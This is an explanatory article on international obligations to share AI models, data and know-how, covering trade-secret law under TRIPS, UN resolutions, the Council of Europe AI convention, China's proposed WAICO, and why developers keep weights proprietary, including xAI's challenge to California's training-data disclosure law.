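# Obligations to share AI technology between countries, and why firms keep their models proprietary

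## What could be transferred, and what counts as an obligation

Obligations to share AI technology between countries are existing or proposed commitments by states with advanced AI industries to pass models, data, skills or safety findings to other states. Supporters argue for sharing mainly on grounds of development and fairness, since few countries can build such systems themselves, and of safety, since a dangerous system in one country can do harm in many. However, the technology belongs mostly to companies. Frontier developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, usually sell the use of their models and keep the models' inner workings secret. Some governments also restrict exports of the technology.

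A present-day AI model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, a long computation that gradually improves the model's predictions on a large amount of data. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run and modify the model. Producing the file requires specialised chips, data and know-how. The know-how includes training recipes, ways of preparing data and lessons from failed runs, and much of it is unwritten. Some developers let anyone download their weights, but these open-weight models often come without the data and methods used to make them.

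### The forms that sharing can take

Technology transfer usually refers to passing on the means and skill to make or run a technology, rather than selling its output. "Sharing AI" can mean either. Suppose a company has trained a model that answers medical questions well, and the health ministry of a poorer country wants it for rural clinics. The company could transfer seven different things to the ministry.

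| Form of sharing | What the ministry can do | What the company can still revoke | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Send questions and read the answers over the internet | Everything: it can close the account or change the model | How the model behaves, and perhaps enough answers to train an imitation (distillation) |
| A copy hosted in the ministry's country | The same, while patient data stay at home | Updates and support; the copy itself only while the company controls the servers | The same, plus the weights if someone breaks into the servers |
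| Downloadable weights | Run the model anywhere, adapt it to local languages, strip out its safeguards | Future versions and, on paper, the licence | The model's structure and finished weights, but not how the company arrived at them |
| Code and data | Train a similar model, given enough chips | Future versions | Much of the production process |
| Know-how | Build and improve models of its own | Further teaching, but nothing that people have already learnt | Which methods work, and which costly failures to skip |
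| Test results | Judge whether the model is safe enough for clinics | Further testing | The model's strengths and weak points, including possible ways to attack it |
| Safety methods | Make its own models safer | Further help | The methods, some of which may also make a model more capable |

The company's control over a hosted copy depends on who runs the servers. If its own staff run them, it can switch the model off, much as it could close an account. If the ministry's staff run them, the company has only a contract and whatever technical locks it built in, and a determined government may get round both. The company cannot recall weights that have been downloaded.

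Which form in the table is most useful depends on a country's aims and resources. Clinics would probably gain most in the first year from the interface, which needs no local data centre, but the ministry would then depend on a foreign company and that company's government. With the weights, the ministry could keep the clinics running through a dispute, but it could not build the next version. That would take know-how, which is slow to transfer because it moves with the people who have it, and which is of little use to a country without chips and electricity. An account to use the interface may be enough for a government that asks for "access to AI", but not for one that asks for independence.

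### What makes a model a trade secret

The international definition of a trade secret comes from the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which binds the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The agreement's own term is "undisclosed information". Article 39, in the WTO's amended text with *Article 31bis*, obliges members to let people and companies prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing such information dishonestly, on three conditions:

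- The information is secret: people in the circles that normally deal with it do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Weights kept on a developer's guarded servers would normally meet all three conditions. Open weights fail the first because they are not secret. A training recipe can qualify even if every technique in it has appeared in a research paper, because Article 39 also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components that are individually well known. Selling a model's answers through an interface does not by itself end the secrecy of its weights, because customers see only the output.

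Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish the invention in return for exclusive rights for a limited term, which under TRIPS must run for at least twenty years from filing. Governments can also grant compulsory licences, which let others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, provided the owner is paid. Article 31*bis* extends these licences to medicines made for export to countries that need them. Article 39, which covers trade secrets, has no equivalent. Permission alone would achieve little anyway, because although a manufacturer can read a patent, a licensee cannot use secret weights until somebody hands over the file.

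Handing over secret information is hard to reverse. Article 39 protects information only "so long as" the three conditions hold, so information that becomes generally known loses protection permanently. The WTO text requires that courts be able to order an infringer to stop and to pay damages, and to act before hearing the other side where delay would probably cause irreparable harm. These orders cannot remove knowledge that competitors have already gained. The minimum rule against dishonest practices covers third parties who knew of a breach of confidence or were grossly negligent in not knowing, but not those who acquired the information innocently.

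Weights make this worse because a copy is perfect, costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn how many copies exist. A theft by one party need not end the legal protection if the industry at large still lacks the file, though that protection may be of little help to the owner.

Article 39 has a separate rule for secrets that governments demand from companies, but it covers only test data that regulators require before they approve medicines or farm chemicals containing new chemical entities. Governments must protect this data against unfair commercial use. They must also keep it secret unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they have taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use. The rule does not cover AI test results, so a developer that submits them must rely on the general conditions above and on the law of the regulator's country.

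### Degrees of obligation

Texts that call for sharing differ greatly in what they demand. From the strongest to the weakest, the main types are these:

1. A duty to transfer: the state must see to it that the recipient gets the means to make or run the technology, and it is in breach if the recipient does not.
2. A duty to give access: an outsider must be able to use or examine the model under set conditions, but receives no copy.
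3. A duty to disclose to a regulator: the developer must give information, such as test results or incident reports, to a public body, which normally keeps it confidential. Competitors get nothing, and other countries get something only if the regulator may pass it on.
4. A best-endeavours clause: the state must try, or must encourage others, without having to achieve a result.
5. A voluntary pledge: a government or company announces that it will share, and breaking the promise costs it reputation but breaches no law.

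The ranking is rough because it combines how much the owner must give up with how strict the legal requirement is. A strict duty to report to a regulator may change a company's conduct more than a vague clause about transfer. The type of document also matters. The word "shall" in a treaty in force creates a legal duty, while the United Nations (UN) General Assembly can only make recommendations to states.

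The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" weakens almost any of these duties. It means that technology is transferred only on conditions its owner accepts, so an owner who finds no conditions acceptable can keep the technology. At most, such a clause commits the parties to negotiate.

Treaties bind states, but states do not own most of the models. A government that promised to transfer one would have to compel the developer by law, pay for a licence, or persuade the company to donate it. Only a government with jurisdiction over the company can compel it, so if the developer's home state had not joined the treaty, the members could only pay or persuade, with some leverage from controlling access to their markets.

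International lawyers draw a related distinction between obligations of result and obligations of means. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) on its AI treaty describes the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights as an obligation of result, meaning that states may choose their own methods provided that the outcome conforms. A duty to transfer a model would similarly let a government choose whether to compel, pay or persuade the firm that owns it. Under a best-endeavours clause, which is an obligation of means, a government could try persuasion, fail, and still have met its obligation.

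### What existing instruments require

In 2024 the General Assembly called for the sharing of AI technology in two resolutions, both limited to non-military AI. The United States introduced resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. More than 120 states co-sponsored the text, which SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* describes as non-binding. The draft that became the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls on states to help developing countries, including by "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer, under the usual condition of mutually agreed terms. The same condition applies to information-sharing among the organisations that build and operate AI systems, so they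 would share even safety information only by consent.

China introduced the other text, resolution 78/311, as JURIST reported in *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). It deals specifically with building up AI capacity in developing countries, but its operative wording, in the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is if anything softer. The Assembly "encourages" states, developed countries in particular, to increase cooperation, and transfer on mutually agreed terms is one item in a list that also includes policy exchanges, technical assistance, staff training and joint laboratories. A government could therefore act on that paragraph by running seminars, without transferring any technology. The preamble refers to equal opportunities in the design and use of AI "while respecting intellectual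 property rights", and on open-source AI the Assembly asks states only to consider benefits and risks as they expand its use.

So the two rival powers put forward texts that agree on the point that matters most to a developer, which is that the owner must consent. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which governments adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future, also calls for mutually agreed terms but uses a firmer verb. Its signatories say they "will enhance partnerships" to provide developing countries with finance, training and technology transfer. The Compact is a political commitment, and *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) classes it as soft law, with some normative weight and no means of enforcement. In 2025 the Assembly followed it with terms of reference for a panel of 40 experts to make scientific assessments of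 AI and a global dialogue to discuss AI governance, according to the United Nations. Neither body has the task of transferring technology.

The only international AI treaty with binding terms is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention obliges its parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no clause on technology transfer and does not require anyone to hand over a model.

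Two articles come closest to an obligation to share technology. Under Article 14, states must take measures so that information about systems that could significantly affect human rights reaches the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, the people affected. This duty covers information about a system, not the system itself. Under Article 25, the parties "shall, as appropriate," exchange useful information about the effects of AI on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research or in the private sector. The words "as appropriate" give each government considerable discretion. The convention largely excludes models that a developer has not yet made available for use, although the Article 25 exchange of information still covers them. It also excludes national defence and, if a state chooses, its national security work.

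The convention also shows how an obligation on states can weaken before it reaches companies. Early drafts covered AI activities by both public bodies and private firms. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that the negotiators dropped that language in July 2023. The treaty now reaches most private firms only through the measures each state chooses. States may apply the treaty's principles to firms or take "other appropriate measures", which according to the Council of Europe can include voluntary ones. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures. The European Union will rely on its AI Act, which binds companies directly. Hoxtell traces the loose wording partly to the United States, which pressed for flexibility over the private sector, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom,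 and partly to European governments that preferred many signatories to an ambitious text. If these states would not bind firms directly even on human rights risks, they would hardly have accepted a duty on firms to give their models away.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* was not yet in force in October 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database then listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. It listed one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the European Union is not a member state.

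A stricter duty could still come later. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention typically sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The Council of Europe's text allows for further agreements of this kind. Villalobos and Maas also warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and they recommend writing firm obligations into the first text wherever states already agree. On the transfer of AI models, states have so far agreed that the owner must consent.

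People disagree about whether they should go further, and four positions recur. Supporters of a duty to share hold that countries with advanced AI owe others the technology itself, and some of them look to new bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China has proposed. Defenders of proprietary models reply that companies will not pay to develop what they must then give away. Advocates of restriction treat the strongest models as a matter of national security and want export controls on them. Supporters of controlled access would let outsiders use or examine a model under set conditions, while the developer keeps the weights.

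## The case for a duty to share

The case for a duty to share starts from how few countries can build advanced AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert body on the subject, reported in July 2026 that institutions in the United States produced 59 of the previous year's notable models, institutions in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, while China had 15 per cent and all other countries had 10 per cent. Private companies developed 91 per cent of the notable models, so they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and access.

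Most rich countries are also short of AI of their own. The Scientific Panel found that most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the expertise even to assess the most capable models.

### Why buying AI may not be enough

A country without its own models can buy the use of foreign ones, as it buys foreign machinery, but supporters of a duty to share argue that it has few suppliers to choose from. According to the Scientific Panel, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in the supply chain: ASML for the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC for making the chips and NVIDIA for designing them. Price is another barrier. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reports in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that the chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times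 as much as developed countries, relative to income per head.

The Scientific Panel also warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, its safeguards and how well it fits local needs. A health ministry might find, for example, that a foreign model answers worse in the local language than in English. The panel reports that current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training text, and that safeguards may miss local forms of abuse, such as scams that use East Africa's mobile-money platforms. Without the weights, the ministry would have to wait for the company to fix such faults.

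The supplier's government may also interfere. Veronika Blablová describes US policy as confusing and fast-changing in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS. She mentions short-lived export licences for foreign access to the models of Anthropic, a US developer. A clinic whose software depends on such a licence could lose the software through a decision its own government had no part in. The Scientific Panel suggests that wider access to computing and investment in regional development would reduce the coercive power of withdrawing computing support and open new markets for the suppliers.

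Poorer countries also bear some of the risk from AI systems they did not build. The Scientific Panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to withstand and repair the damage. On this view, exposure to the risk can give a country a claim to safety knowledge and testing skills, even if it does not want to train a model.

### What developing countries and the UN ask for

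At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 delegations addressed AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told a Security Council session on AI that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or recipients of standards they had little part in shaping. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize warned that poor governance of AI could leave developing countries dependent on foreign technologies and rules.

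Most of these speakers were asking for a say in the rules, not for the technology itself. A government could sit on every standards committee without receiving a single model. But Wagner's complaint about "mere users" implies a demand for more than a say in the rules, since a country can stop being only a user if it acquires the means to build, adapt or at least inspect AI systems.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to build capacity in developing countries. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, has proposed a technology hub. Neither would oblige a company or its home government to hand over a model. The fund is also small for its purpose. By UNCTAD's count, which the Scientific Panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Divided equally among them, $3 billion would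 give each about $25 million, which might pay for training and some computing time but not for building frontier models.

The Scientific Panel offers premises for a duty to share but does not endorse one, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It says that the fund may help, and that coalitions of countries may have to pool data, money, computing power, energy and talent. It also lists measures such as cheaper access to models for local developers, computing credits, joint doctoral programmes and secondments for regulators, all of which companies and governments could offer voluntarily.

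The panel's report served as background for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts that the UN convened all 193 member states. The United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* lists access to AI applications, skills in high-performance computing, and open-source software, data and models on the agenda. The United States and China, which have most of the technology, disagreed about what the world needs from them. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the United States argued against heavy regulation, saying it would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI.

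### China's proposals and WAICO

China had made a similar argument a year earlier. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in English as Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a potential international public good. At the same time, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). President Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer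 to the call of the global South, according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Despite that promise, the agreement appears to provide for cooperation and not for transfer. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through its main provisions, and nothing in his account obliges a member to hand over technology. Under Article 2, WAICO is to bridge the AI divide by promoting wider access to AI technologies and services. Article 3 limits its work to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

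- building a platform to match supply and demand among members
- cooperating on capacity-building
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint work on an open-source ecosystem
- supporting the UN's work on AI and cooperating with other international organisations.

The matching platform is the function closest to technology transfer. A member that needed a model for detecting crop disease could use it to look for a supplier, but the platform depends on suppliers being willing. In practice, this reliance on willing suppliers resembles the "mutually agreed terms" of the General Assembly's resolutions.

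A duty could still emerge later. WAICO's members sit on its Council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Magliveras suggests that the organisation could eventually produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. These would presumably bind only its members, and the United States is not one. Since US and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, a duty to transfer would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies. A member that disliked the duty could leave on a year's notice.

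WAICO's resources are also uncertain. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if this does not distort the organisation's purposes. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras sees this as a way to start quickly, but warns that the organisation's future will be in doubt if few other states join.

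So far, China has offered training, seminars, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI-powered weather-warning system. Blablová, writing for CEIAS, thinks WAICO mainly brings together activities that China already carries out with individual countries, but that it appeals to countries hoping to gain AI capabilities. China's offers would help a country use AI and perhaps train some of its engineers, but they fall well short of what it would need to build a leading model.

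The World Internet Conference report goes further, calling for a "controllable and secure multilateral mechanism for technology sharing and transfer" to bring algorithms, computing power and data to countries that started late. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the report, working with experts from universities, companies and other organisations, most of them Chinese. The report cites the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS as a precedent. The best known of these, Article 66.2, requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but the companies can refuse.

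An AI mechanism of the same kind could, for example, oblige the United States and China to offer tax relief to developers that train foreign engineers or license their weights cheaply. The report does not specify who would owe what to whom, or which technologies are too dangerous to share, though the words "controllable and secure" imply that some would be. It is more specific about money, proposing development funds through the World Bank and regional banks, AI bonds, partnerships with private investors to build computing centres, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets.

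### Resources, access and profits

The effect of a duty to share would depend on what countries share. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, divides benefit sharing into sharing the resources for making AI, access to finished systems, and profits.

Sharing resources such as chips and data would do the most for a country's independence, because local engineers could train models for their own languages and institutions. It also carries the greatest security risk. The same chips can train a model for farmers or one for cyberattacks, and a government could resell or divert them. A computing centre may stand idle if the electricity is unreliable or few people know how to run it.

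Access is quicker and cheaper to provide. Through an interface, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, but the recipient depends on the developer's goodwill. Downloadable weights remove that dependence, but the developer can then no longer refuse dangerous requests, as the Scientific Panel also notes.

Sharing profits does not spread dangerous capabilities. A government could spend the money on nurses or power lines if it needed those more than software. But money alone does not give a country engineers who can build or check a model, and a corrupt government might waste it. There may also be little to distribute for years if AI companies lose money or reinvest what they earn. None of the UN or Chinese proposals described above would give poorer countries a fixed share of profits.

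### Fairness or a bargain

Supporters argue, partly on grounds of equity, that countries with advanced AI should share it. They say people should not lose the benefits of a very useful technology because of where they were born, and that countries exposed to its risks are owed some of its gains. Guterres made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he compared AI to climate change and described both as questions of who has power and who is denied it.

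The bargaining argument is based instead on the interests of the countries that lead in AI. Because the harm from a dangerous model can cross borders, safety rules that cover only two or three countries leave gaps. But to follow such rules, a government may have to pay for inspectors, delay useful products or turn away a developer that wants to build a data centre. If it expects to gain little from AI, it has little reason to do this, so the leading countries may have to offer something in return. The World Internet Conference report objects that developed countries set the standards while latecomers bear heavy compliance costs and have hardly any influence. It also cites the international nuclear system, which combines inspections with technical assistance.

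The two arguments lead to different policies. Under the equity argument, most help should go to the neediest countries, whether or not they could endanger anyone. A bargain would favour countries whose cooperation matters most for safety, such as a middle-income country with cheap electricity and large data centres. A very poor country with no data centres might get almost nothing, because its promise not to train dangerous models would be worth little.

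They also differ on whether the supplier should be able to take the benefits back. A bargain lasts only if a country would lose more by breaking the rules than it would gain. Suppose following the rules costs a government $50 million a year and the AI services it receives in return are worth $80 million a year. If the supplier can cut off the services, the government has a reason to follow the rules. If the supplier has already handed over weights that provide the same services, the government can break the rules, save the $50 million and keep the services. A supplier could limit this problem by releasing new models in stages, although the old models would remain in use.

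A bargain that offers access in return for following safety rules works best if the access can be revoked, but revocable access keeps countries in the dependence that the equity argument is meant to end. A mixed arrangement could give countries training, health applications and older models without conditions, and access to the newest systems only while they followed the safety rules. They would still depend on others for the newest systems, but a dispute over inspections would not cut off the health applications their clinics use.

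The bargain also depends on leading governments wanting safety enough to share AI in exchange for it. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump told the UN that AI risks were vastly overblown, according to The Straits Times. A government that holds this view has little reason to share AI in return for other countries guarding against those risks, though it might share AI to win markets or allies. The equity argument faces a different difficulty, since leading governments would have to give up an advantage mainly because they ought to.

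### Whether access would help

One objection to both arguments is that access to AI does little for a country without reliable electricity, skilled people and working institutions. The Scientific Panel agrees with much of this. It says that access produces economic gains only once people build AI into their daily work. Adoption of this kind takes money, data, training and changes in how organisations run.

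The panel's examples show how much the benefits of AI depend on these conditions. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved thousands of them from losing their sight. It was used with an existing care network that made sure patients received treatment. A clinic that could detect the disease but had nowhere to send its patients would save the sight of very few. About a third of teachers reported using AI in 2024, and the most common reason the others gave for not using it was a lack of knowledge and skills.

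Economic forecasts carry similar conditions. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly closed gaps in power, connectivity and skills, according to The Straits Times. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 per cent over ten years in the right circumstances, a useful but modest gain of about 0.4 per cent a year. The difference between the forecasts suggests that nobody knows how large the benefits would be, so it is hard to say how much a duty to share would be worth.

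Supporters can accept this objection and ask for more than access. The World Internet Conference report criticises current projects as short-term and calls for lasting support for skills, regulation and infrastructure. AI companies can license models and train engineers, but many poor countries most lack infrastructure such as power grids, which is a matter for governments and development banks. The objection therefore limits the duty to share AI but does not refute it. Sharing would at first do the most good where a hospital network, a school system or a local software industry could already use a model.

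### Whether sharing deepens dependence

McNeil raises a nearly opposite concern, that AI could spread successfully and leave poorer countries more dependent. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026), he points out that a country can build data centres through its own companies and still rely on NVIDIA chips, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, and OpenAI models, so control stays abroad even as local capacity grows. He expects the Global Fund on AI to have the same effect if large technology companies contribute computing time, expertise and models, because recipients would build their services around the donors' products. He concludes that spreading AI quickly and reducing the market power of its largest producers are different goals, and that the UN pursues the first while warning about the concentration of power.

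China's offers raise a similar concern. Blablová, writing for CEIAS, suggests that Chinese norms and standards may spread more through infrastructure and models than through WAICO's documents. A country that replaced a US supplier with a Chinese one would still depend on a foreign supplier, though being able to choose between the two would improve its bargaining position.

Concern about dependence on foreign suppliers is a good reason to be careful about how AI is shared, but a weaker reason to refuse it. A ministry that rejected all foreign models would avoid depending on their makers, but it would have no model, perhaps for many years. It could reduce its dependence by keeping patient records in a format that any supplier's system can read, requiring long notice before a service ends, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. The Global Fund on AI could help by accepting money instead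 of donors' own products and letting recipients choose their suppliers. These measures would not give a country control over chips or the next generation of models, which would require the resources and know-how that companies are least willing to share.

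## The firms' case for keeping models proprietary, and the trade rules that support it

Companies keep their models and know-how secret mainly because they expect to lose money by sharing them. xAI, the US developer of the Grok models, argues in a court filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that companies are unlikely to invest the time and money that new products need if they cannot protect the methods behind them. It adds that makers of fertilisers, aircraft parts and drinks have all relied on trade secrets.

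### Cheap copies of expensive models

The gap between the cost of developing a product and the cost of copying it is unusually wide for AI. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing by comparison. The weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. They would fit on one hard drive and take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

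The copier still has to run the model, which is expensive. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips in its setup for running the model Kimi K3. But the original developer also has to pay for chips to run its model, so the copier still saves the whole cost of development.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and sells 100 million monthly subscriptions over the model's life, each costing $10 in computing. It has to charge $20 per subscription to break even. A rival with a copy of the weights breaks even at just over $10. If competition pushes the price down to $12, the rival makes a profit, while the developer recovers at most $200 million of its $1 billion. Investors who expected this would not fund the model.

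Real markets are less harsh than this example but follow the same pattern. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers with hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Yet the Linux Foundation reported that providers of closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The figures come from different years, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that open-weight models attract a lot of use and earn their makers little.

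Some companies still publish their models' weights, perhaps to win users for other services, but they usually don't disclose how they made the models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which included the full data recipe. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how closed these releases are.

The economic argument is therefore strongest for the newest models and the know-how behind them. An older model earns less, so its developer loses less by sharing it. The argument is also against sharing without payment, since a government that paid a developer for its lost profits would leave the incentive to invest intact. Those payments would require a great deal of money. The proposed $3 billion Global Fund on AI would cover the development of only three models like the one in the example, before any compensation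 for lost profits.

### Why secrets are hard to sell

Selling information is also difficult because of what economists call Arrow's information paradox, which the US economist Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, but then they no longer need to pay for it. If a developer offers a foreign ministry a training recipe that it says will cut computing costs by 30 per cent, the ministry's engineers cannot check the figure without reading the recipe, and once they have read it they can use it without paying.

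The paradox affects weights less than know-how. A ministry can learn what a finished model can do by testing it through an interface for a month, without seeing the weights. It cannot test know-how this way, so the knowledge that would most increase a country's independence is also the hardest to buy.

Confidentiality agreements solve part of the problem. If a seller can sue a buyer who misuses a secret, it can more safely show the secret before the sale, so legal protection can encourage transfer as well as prevent it. Across borders, however, the seller may have to sue in the buyer's courts, and the buyer may be the government. The two sides could instead agree that the ministry will pay only if a model trained with the recipe reaches a certain score. Without an arrangement like these, a duty to negotiate "on mutually agreed terms" can fail even when both sides want a deal, because they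 cannot settle on a price.

### Investors, security and recall

Managers also answer to investors, who paid for a model that only the company can sell. A company that guards its weights carelessly could lose both trade-secret protection and customers. Some security duties are also set by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft.

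Sharing makes those duties harder to meet. A developer that keeps its weights in three data centres and sends copies to 30 ministries has 33 sites to protect but controls only three, and a thief needs only one weak site to steal the weights. This is a reason to set strict hosting conditions or share only a few copies, but not necessarily to refuse to share at all. Investors' interests are an even weaker reason to refuse, because governments often override them in the public interest, for example through taxes and product safety rules.

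Developers also point out that they cannot recall published weights if people misuse them. Suppose criminals find, six months after a model's release, that it can help them break into hospital networks. If they use the model through an interface, the developer can close their accounts and add a safeguard the same day, but if they have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the old version and remove any safeguards it had.

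A government could make up for lost profits by paying the developer, but payment would not undo this harm. The argument applies mainly to publishing a model's weights, and much less to offering the model through an interface or keeping a copy on servers the developer controls. It is also weaker for an older model whose dangers people have had years to discover. Developers disagree about the argument, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published the weights of leading models.

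### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, shows how secretive developers are. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses its main data sources, the computing power it used and its safety test results. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

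Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time and required more useful information for several of them. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30 per cent of those contacted agreeing to report on themselves, down from 74 per cent the year before. The researchers had to collect information on six companies themselves.

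But some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, while OpenAI's fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by five.

Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Six of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. A company can publish its models' weights and still withhold much other information, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do, with scores of 32 and 26.

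IBM, by contrast, scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues conclude from this that transparency depends more on how much each company cares about it than on industry-wide pressures. IBM's score is evidence that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on such information. None of them makes the models that rivals would most like to copy, so they probably lose less by being open.

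Only one of the 100 indicators measures whether the weights are open, so a company could in principle score 99 without giving anyone a copy of its model.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI has gone to court to avoid disclosing more. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists the topics a summary must address. They include:

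- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate amount of data
- whether the data include copyrighted or personal material
- how the developer cleaned the data and when it collected them.

The law covers models released since 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. It does not require developers to publish the data itself, their code or their weights.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day, which it says reveals no trade secrets. It argues that complying in full would help its competitors. A model is only as good as its training data, according to xAI, so developers spend heavily on finding sources that their rivals do not use, and a detailed description would help rivals to imitate the model or improve their own. Consumers, it argues, care how well a model performs and not what went into it. xAI claims that the law violates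 the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation, by forcing it to speak, and by being too vague.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without identifying its own secrets. According to PPC Land's account of the order, the company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

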